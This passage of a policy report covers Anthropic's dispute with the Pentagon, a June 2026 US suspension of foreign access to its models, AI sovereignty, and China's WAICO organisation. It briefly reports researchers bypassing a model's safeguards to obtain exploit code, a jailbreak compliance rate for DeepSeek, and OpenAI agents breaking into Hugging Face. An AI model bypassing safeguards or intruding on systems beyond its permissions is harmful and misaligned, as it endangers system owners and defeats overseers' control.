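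On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the department denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

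### Which humans should be in control

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. An officer who plans an operation around an AI system also needs to know that it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) says the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". If every supplier set its own terms, two units could face different limits because they had bought different software.

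This argument supports the government's right to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify punishing a company for refusing its terms. A manufacturer that won't sell a part for a use it considers unsafe leaves the army free to buy elsewhere, and its engineers may know about faults that the buyer doesn't. A refusal constrains the government more when only a few companies can supply a comparable AI model, because a restriction they all adopted would work like a law that nobody had voted for.

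Both sides can say they are defending human control. For the Pentagon, the humans are the president and the chain of command, and a company that can refuse their instructions weakens their control. For Anthropic, they include the person who should decide on an attack and the citizens whom the state might watch. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the government wants to set the goals and have the system achieve them reliably, while Anthropic wants to exclude certain goals and methods. Anthropic's restriction on weapons could keep Claude out of a fully autonomous drone, but the military could build the same drone with another model, in which case no human would have gained any control.

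### What Congress would have to decide

A statute could settle much of this dispute because it would apply to the military whatever model it used. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed one that would require human authorisation for autonomous weapons to kill, forbid the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. A statute would also answer the government's objection to taking orders from a vendor, because elected legislators would set the limits.

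The difficult part is defining the human decision. If Congress required a person to approve every shot, ships could not defend themselves against a volley of missiles. Requiring only "appropriate" judgment would turn the existing policy into law without making it much stricter. A workable rule could exempt the defence of ships and bases against incoming weapons, and otherwise limit the area, time and number of attacks that one approval covers. The earlier UN drafts contain similar limits. Congress could also require tests of how often a system mistakes civilians for fighters in the conditions where the military plans to use it.

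The statute's surveillance rules would have to cover data that agencies buy as well as data they collect. The statute would also need to specify what happens when a supplier refuses to allow a lawful use. Congress could let the supplier decline new work but require it to maintain existing systems for a fixed period, so that soldiers did not lose a tool during an operation. Congress could also reserve the supply-chain label for cases where there is evidence of sabotage, foreign control or a similar threat, and leave ordinary disagreements over terms to procurement law.

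Enforcement would be harder than in hospitals or benefits offices, because most of the records would be secret and the people affected might be dead or abroad. An inspector general with access to mission logs could check how often a person approved an attack and what information that person saw. Congress would need to give that inspector the right to report violations to its committees without the defense secretary's permission.

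## The June 2026 suspension of access and the search for alternatives

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how the military could use Claude, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide for 18 days. The episode revived a search, already under way in Europe and India, for AI that another country could not cut off.

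### Eighteen days in June

President Trump had signed an order on the most capable AI models ten days earlier. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer to let the government test such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their hacking abilities. The order says that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing.

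| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| June 12 | Commerce bars all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts some trusted partners, for Mythos only |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
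| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models kept running.

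The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If so, the technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders check the opposing view. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, later said the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks".

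Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops harmless programming requests more often. On the day Commerce made its first exemptions, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. The government had taken Anthropic's models off the market and influenced who received OpenAI's within a month of an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

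### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might help the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.

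It is also unclear whether a Canadian who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the user never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. But the export rules treat the finished, machine-readable form of a program more leniently than its source code, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

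Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the government could try the same method again.

### Who lost access

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said the order had cut off hospitals, companies and researchers from Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

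The suspension harmed people who protect computer systems, among others. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it, and the same order a year later could have done far more harm.

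### How the exclusion worked

The suspension confirmed that a rented model is a club good, and that the supplier's government can exclude users from it. Anthropic could disable a model for everyone within hours, but it could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans. Identity checks would make it easier to tell them apart, and therefore to carry out a future order against foreigners.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the letter of June 12 could not have recalled the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a release, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

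In November the United States tightened its controls on chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Brazilian hospital running a downloaded model could keep using it on its existing machines, but its supplier might need a US licence to sell it more.

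### The "kill switch" dispute

European politicians called the suspension proof of an American "kill switch". On July 16 the State Department sent its diplomats a cable with arguments against that phrase, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Diplomats were to say that there was "no government 'magic button'" and that "pausing narrow uses or requiring a 30-day testing window" did not amount to a kill switch. Neither description fits what happened in June, because Commerce had barred foreigners from every use of the two models and the 30-day test was voluntary.

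Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. His Finnish colleague Aura Salla said that American threats against countries such as Denmark had created mistrust, and that the Americans had given no sign of being "reliable partners". According to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, complained that the order treated a trusted partner like everyone else.

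Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the incident was not a deliberate attack on Europe. The facts support him on motive, since the order applied to all foreigners and followed a security report. But a hospital that loses its software is just as badly off whether or not it was targeted. The hospital's control over its software depends on whether a foreign government can stop the service, as one did in June.

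Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, traces this power to American sanctions and export-control laws, which override a supplier's contracts. European ownership of a service would not remove the power as long as the service ran on American chips, software or updates. Chavez wants the United States to cut off allies only on narrow grounds, give them notice, and keep essential services such as health care running even in an emergency. He would write these limits first into export deals and later into law, because a president can withdraw a promise overnight.

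In August, five U.S. senators asked the administration to explain its standards, the legal authorities it was using and how a company could appeal. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its framework for new models by mid-October, and it was unclear whether companies could share covered models with other governments.

### Measuring the concentration

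Other governments' worries reflect how few countries and companies produce advanced AI. The model counts below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The national compute shares come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, and the company share comes from a separate Epoch AI dataset. The usage figures come from Microsoft, which estimated how many working-age people used generative AI in late 2025, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimated businesses' spending on language models that year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first in Menlo's estimate.

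| Measure | By country | By company |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 |
| AI compute | United States 72%, China about 10% (chips since 2022) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together 71% (end of 2025) |
| Use | United Arab Emirates 64% of working-age people, Singapore 61%, United States 28% | Anthropic 40% of business spending, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |

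The model count depends on someone's judgment of what is notable, and it gives a minor release the same weight as a major one. A model whose authors work in two countries counts for both. The UN panel's higher figures for 2025 probably reflect later additions to the list.

The national compute figure of about 70% estimates where chips ended up, while the company figure, also about 70%, covers who owns them. Neither shows who rents them, so a Kenyan start-up using an American cloud service does not appear in either. Smuggling also distorts the national shares. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

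Microsoft's figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Even so, they show that a country can use AI widely without producing much of it. Singapore's rate of use is more than twice the American rate, but Singapore is not among the countries in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025.

Spending figures leave out free models, which matters most for China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Yet Chinese models accounted for 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Download counts do not measure use either, because one person may download a model and never run it while another serves a million people from a single copy.

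### Publicly funded models and computers

Several governments had begun paying for alternatives before the suspension. Their programmes differ greatly in size and purpose.

| Programme | Public funding | Capacity | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | About 20 million francs over four years for the wider research programme, plus supercomputer time | Training on up to 4,096 chips | Open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, released in September 2025 |
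| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips by the end of 2025 | Cheap computing time; Indian models with up to 105 billion parameters in February 2026 |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, shared with member states | 19 sites selected by late 2025; JUPITER, the largest machine, has about 24,000 chips | Computing time and support for researchers and companies |
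| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | A 2023 task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years; in 2025 the government offered up to $35 million for an operations centre | Computing time from public agencies and companies | A pilot that had served more than 400 research teams by August 2025 |
| CalCompute, California | The 2025 law guaranteed none | The law specified none | A plan due by January 1, 2027, if the state funds the work |

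Apertus, built by two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, is the closest of these to a public good. Its developers published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. At one byte per parameter, the larger model's weights fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. In the developers' tests, it roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model of the same size, on general knowledge, but was weaker than leading open models at mathematics and programming. A hospital could use it to draft letters in several languages, but it was not a substitute for Fable.

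India chose to subsidise compute and let companies and researchers decide what to build. The government said the average price was about 65 rupees an hour per chip, less than a dollar. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received access to 4,096 chips. The programme has produced Indian models, but its chips come from American designers, so it gives India more independence from foreign model companies than from foreign governments.

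Europe's AI factories offer researchers and companies computing time and advice, and give small firms priority. The factories cannot match the largest private data centres. Stanford's report puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. If each chip counts as one H100, JUPITER has about 0.14% of the total and India's 38,000 chips make up about 0.2%.

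The European Commission has much bigger plans. Just before the suspension, it proposed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package meant to attract €422 billion over a decade. Nolan reports that the Commission had not settled the financing, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

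The two American programmes address the problem of researchers being priced out in a country that already has the leading companies. An American university may not be able to afford the chips for an experiment, but it doesn't need protection from a foreign government to run one. NAIRR has helped some researchers, although the operations centre's budget is little more than 1% of what the task force proposed for the whole resource. CalCompute could offer similar help in California if the state builds it.

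### Relying on Chinese open weights

The cheapest alternative is to download a Chinese model. Several recent ones perform close to the best American models, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), a commentary from a Berlin think tank. Using one does not require a national training programme, and a user who has the hardware can keep running a copy whatever Beijing or Washington decides.

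American restrictions make this option more attractive. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's 2025 share of the chatbot market at about 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all countries where American services are limited or unavailable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because safeguards against hackers kept it from using American ones, according to the senators' letter.

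The senators also warned of censorship, espionage and security weaknesses. Running the weights locally can keep data from reaching the Chinese developer, but it doesn't remove political bias or hidden flaws from training. In 2025 American government testers found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The testers work for a government that competes with China, but the gap is large. Users also depend on the developer for improvements, because a company that publishes this year's model can keep the next one closed and leave users abroad with an ageing copy.

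### Duplication or insurance

The July cable instructed American diplomats to describe building competing AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called efforts to replace American technology with national products "backward and counterproductive". A sound economic argument supports this position. AI models are non-rival, so once one country has trained a model, a second country that spends the same amount on an equivalent one adds little that sharing the first could not have provided.

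That argument depends on the first country continuing to share. The cable's reassurance about American companies' infrastructure was "They build it. It's yours." But a data centre in Warsaw may still need American updates, replacement chips and licences. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the suspension had undercut Washington's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. Washington's export programme had attracted 78 applications by July.

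The case for independence is easier to judge as insurance. Suppose a country would lose $20 million for each day without an AI service, and each year has a 5% chance of an 18-day suspension:

expected yearly loss = 0.05 × 18 × $20 million = $18 million

On these invented figures, a backup that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $18 million a year. That could pay for running an older open model on local machines and training staff to switch to it, but it would not justify spending $1 billion a year on a national frontier model. The calculation leaves out political pressure. A government that fears a cut-off may give way in a trade dispute even if no suspension happens, and avoiding that concession could be worth much more than $18 million.

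Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. Her advice suits hospitals and schools better than cyber defence, where a small advantage in finding flaws may decide whether an attack succeeds.

### Sovereignty and the public good

AI sovereignty means a country can run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's or company's permission. It does not require the country to share anything. France's domestic intelligence agency replaced the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, according to *Trump’s AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*. The change may give France more control, but it does not help a clinic in Senegal. If France built a frontier model and sold access to it, the clinic would face the same risk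 of exclusion, from France instead of the United States.

A country can benefit from open models without being able to produce them. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers controls how its staff use it, but not what Chinese developers release next. Apertus combines domestic production with open use on a modest scale, because Swiss public institutions built it and people elsewhere can run and change it without Swiss permission.

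Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the cost and reduce duplication, but a model reserved for those countries would be a club good with more members. If they published the weights, other countries could free-ride on the project.

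## China's cooperation organization and the American refusal of global governance

Most countries cannot afford a frontier model, even if they share the cost, so they have to decide whose AI to rely on. China and the United States are both seeking their support. China has founded an intergovernmental organisation and promises training and services. The United States offers its companies' products and rejects any international authority over AI.

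### China's position since 2023

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023. Under these principles, developers should keep AI under human control, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. In it, China also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, and supported UN talks on an international body to govern AI. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the initiative to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution on AI.

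At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The conference also released an action plan on global AI governance, three days after the Trump administration announced its own AI plan, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*. The article treats China's plan as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading, because China issued it through a conference, and expects the American plan to direct policy more closely.

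A year later, in the Shanghai speech quoted at the start of the first section, Xi said that keeping AI under human control would take laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Governments would run most of these, so the people in control would largely be officials. Xi then opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, apparently a reference to American limits on chip sales. China also restricts strategic exports, and it tightened its controls on rare-earth minerals in 2025.

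### Public goods that a state supplies

Two English versions of the 2025 action plan differ on whether AI is already a public good. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that it "can also be" one. By the economists' definition, a model is not a public good if its owner can refuse access, so the first version is wrong about such models. The second could express a goal, but it leaves open what anyone must do to reach it.

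Chinese officials and newspapers use "international public goods" broadly. 人民日报 (2026), the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, applies the term to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China finances and builds railways, ports and other projects abroad. The newspaper reports more than 4,000 projects worth over $1 trillion. A port does not meet the economic definition of a public good, because its operator can turn ships away and ships sometimes have to queue for a crane. The term fits in the Chinese sense because a state organises the projects and offers them to other countries.

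This usage has a Western parallel in the work of the American economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in 1986 that, without a world government, leading countries had to supply international public goods such as open markets and emergency credit. He worried that they might stop doing so, and a country that relies on another state's AI services has the same worry.

China's most useful contribution to AI as a public good, in the economic sense, is probably its open-weight models. Participants in the July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through these models than through diplomatic commitments. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that the models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. That is more than once per person on Earth, so the figure must include many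 repeated and automated downloads.

Chinese companies have no duty to keep publishing their models. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026) encourages open source but would "respect the independent choices of enterprises" and protect intellectual property, so a company could withhold its next model without contradicting the statement.

### The agreement that founded WAICO

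Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). More countries signed later, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members.

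| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
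| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The list includes no EU or G7 member. India, South Korea and Australia are also missing. Thailand is missing too, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40% by ordinary population figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

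Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has described the agreement article by article. WAICO has four aims:

- to develop human-centric AI that is available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create a fair, open environment for AI development;
- to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries;
- to deal jointly with AI's risks and promote safe, ethical AI.

The organization covers only civilian AI. To pursue its four aims, it can match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help train people, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source work. It is also supposed to support the UN's work on AI. The aims include safety but do not specify who must be able to correct or stop an AI system.

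WAICO has two organs. The Council, made up of the members, takes decisions and elects its own chair, and the Secretariat carries the decisions out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend a Council session. They first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The smallest majority that could pass a disputed decision is therefore

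votes needed = 2/3 × (2/3 × number of members), rounded up at each step

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if everyone there votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 38 members, fewer than half (18) could settle a question for the whole organisation. The number could be even smaller if abstentions do not count as voting, as is usual in such bodies. Magliveras warns that in an organisation of three, a single vote in favour could be enough if two members attended and one abstained.

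WAICO can start this small because its agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. Two more ratifications were still needed. Magliveras thinks the low threshold helps the organisation begin quickly but puts its future in doubt if few others ratify.

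Members will pay yearly dues based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses to divide its costs among countries. The Council may also consider a country's wealth. It can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a donor if the Council agreed. The organisation can also earn revenue from projects.

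The clearest duty in Magliveras's account is to pay these dues. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes. Magliveras describes no duty to publish a model, share chips, keep a person in charge of an AI system or admit inspectors. He raises the possibility that WAICO could later issue binding rules without a new treaty, but governments that joined an organisation committed to respecting their sovereignty may be reluctant to accept them.

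### What China has promised to deliver

Xi attached three pledges to the founding of WAICO, all for the next five years.

| Pledge | Who would benefit | What the pledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places in AI training and seminars | Developing countries | How long a course must last, and how the places are divided |
| Centres for cooperation on using AI | Six groups: Southeast Asian, Arab, African, and Latin American and Caribbean states, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | What each centre will do, and its budget |
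| Access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system | 30 countries | Which countries, and who maintains the system afterwards |

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if spread evenly over more than 100 developing countries. A short seminar could count the same as a long course. The training could still help a small weather service or health ministry with only a few people who understand AI, but it would not produce the engineers needed to train large models.

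Xi gave no yearly targets, so less than five months later it is too early to judge whether China is on schedule. In 2031, the weather system could be judged by how many countries still receive warnings in time to act on them and whether their own staff can keep it working. WAICO's progress is easier to track. China proposed the organisation in July 2025, had an agreement ready to sign a year later and ratified the agreement within four months, but in November 2026 the organisation was still preparing to operate.

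### Objections to China's programme

Speakers at the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said it lacked Western members and had few African participants and few high-level signatories. It does lack Western members, but the claim about African participation is hard to reconcile with SESEC's list, on which ten of the original 29 signatories are African. Those who signed also included three deputy prime ministers, from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The criticism about commitments is stronger, because the agreement creates an organisation and leaves its programmes for later.

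Another objection concerns Chinese influence. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and is far ahead of the other members in AI. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technical capabilities and asks whether the result will be "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Members could adopt such standards without pressure or a vote. Suppose WAICO recommends a format for recording how a medical AI system was tested, and Chinese suppliers already use it. A health ministry with few engineers would probably adopt the format, and suppliers from other countries would then have to adapt.

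China answers that the existing system excludes most of the world. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argues for WAICO on the grounds that developing countries are badly under-represented and governance is fragmented. The first claim is persuasive, since a WAICO member has a vote in the Council but none in the G7 or the boardroom of an AI company. But WAICO may increase the fragmentation because it does not include the EU, India or the United States, even though it is supposed to work with the UN.

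Critics also point to how China governs AI at home, where the state requires companies to steer what their systems show people. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, one contributor says that China champions state control under the name of sovereignty. WAICO's respect for sovereignty would protect a government that uses AI to track its critics as much as one that wants health software in its own language. People control the AI in both cases, but the citizens affected may have no say.

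The remaining objection is that Chinese companies may keep their best models closed. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but in 2025 offered Qwen3-Max only through its own services. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants saw Chinese companies moving towards a mix of open and closed releases under commercial pressure. If this continues, foreign users will have to use the newer models through the companies' services, which the Chinese government could interrupt much as the American government interrupted Fable.

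Tsinghua University's *Beyond the AI race* defends China's approach as an attempt to widen access to AI and argues that no country can manage loss of control, cyberattacks or biological misuse alone. WAICO's aims include tackling risks jointly, but SESEC reports that its three stated priorities are building capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. Few of WAICO's members develop frontier models, so they have more to gain from access than from safety rules.

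### Why the United States refuses

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Too much regulation, he said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, which may protect them from smaller competitors. He warned governments that buying cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian states could give those states some control over the buyers' networks.

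The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It runs to 28 pages and came with three executive orders (Mok, 2025, *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*). Just Security summarises its aim as American dominance through speeding up innovation, easing regulation and promoting American technology abroad. Under the plan, officials were also to resist Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN, and to export complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. The plan supported open models too, so the two governments do not disagree about open weights as such.

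In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump took the same position at the General Assembly a year later.

Growth is one of the American government's three main reasons for rejecting global governance of AI. A rule that delays a useful medical tool by a year harms the patients it would have helped, but regulators tend to overlook those patients because nobody can name them. A worldwide rule would delay the tool everywhere, so no country could show the others that they had been too cautious.

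American officials also distrust central control. Many UN members censor their own citizens, and a global authority might let them impose their preferences on AI that Americans use. International rules are also hard to repeal, because governments that benefit from them can block changes. Someone who thinks power over AI should be spread across many independent centres, as OpenAI's leaders say they do, could accept this argument without sharing Trump's politics.

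The third reason is rivalry with China. If international rules slowed American companies while China ignored the rules, the United States could lose its military and economic lead. Washington would need a way to check whether China was complying, but the existing UN bodies cannot inspect data centres.

These are good arguments against a powerful world regulator, but no such regulator exists. The UN's scientific panel is not even allowed to recommend policies, and the United States still voted against it. The United States also does not object to control by its own government. According to Tanner and colleagues, a memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, 2026 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A week later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Because there was no global governance,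 an American department decided what access people outside the United States had.

The Trump administration rejects any general international authority over AI but appears willing to cooperate on a defined task. In his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to help verify the treaty that bans biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

### The American alternative

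The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The new partners included the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI.

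Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and participants in the July meeting asked what the initiative had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. In its first call for projects, the State Department expected to make three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first project is a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports. The platform could help companies that build data centres, but a hospital that rents AI would gain little from it directly.

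The EU joined Pax Silica while Fable was still switched off. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Tanner and colleagues mention no such guarantee.

### Why countries joined or stayed out

Brazil had diplomatic reasons to join WAICO. It belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and South Africa, and led the group in 2025, when BRICS issued a statement on governing AI. Magliveras reports a suggestion that WAICO grew out of this work. Membership also required Brazil to give up little, because the agreement does not stop it from buying American AI or attending Western meetings. France had invited Brazil and Kenya, another founding member of WAICO, to the G7 summit the month before.

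American policy may have made a second supplier more attractive. The Commerce Department's November rule imposed new chip licence requirements on five countries, three of which (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are members of WAICO. The rule gives them a reason to stay, though all three joined before it.

India also belongs to BRICS but did not sign. Its hesitation predates the agreement. Vision IAS's *Beijing’s WAICO could determine new global AI order. India must be vigilant* (2025) summarises an Indian newspaper article whose headline states the concern. India has a disputed border with China and also wants to speak for developing countries, an ambition it pursued by hosting the AI summit in New Delhi. Joining a Shanghai-based organisation would have strengthened a rival for that role.

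The EU, whose members already have binding AI rules, is absent from WAICO. A commentary from the Hungarian university Ludovika argues that the EU's approach is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO, and that European states outside the EU are mostly absent because the Council of Europe bases its work on human rights. The EU also disagrees with the United States, since it welcomed the UN panel that Washington opposed and regulates the companies that Washington wants to leave unregulated.

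Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and neither side stopped it. A country with minerals to sell and no frontier model has good reason to deal with both powers. Dealing with both becomes harder if the two powers adopt incompatible technical standards. Participants in the July meeting feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would deepen the world's division into two camps.

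### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have kept talking. They held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and in November agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump visited China from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese assessment from Fudan University, credits the leaders' meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

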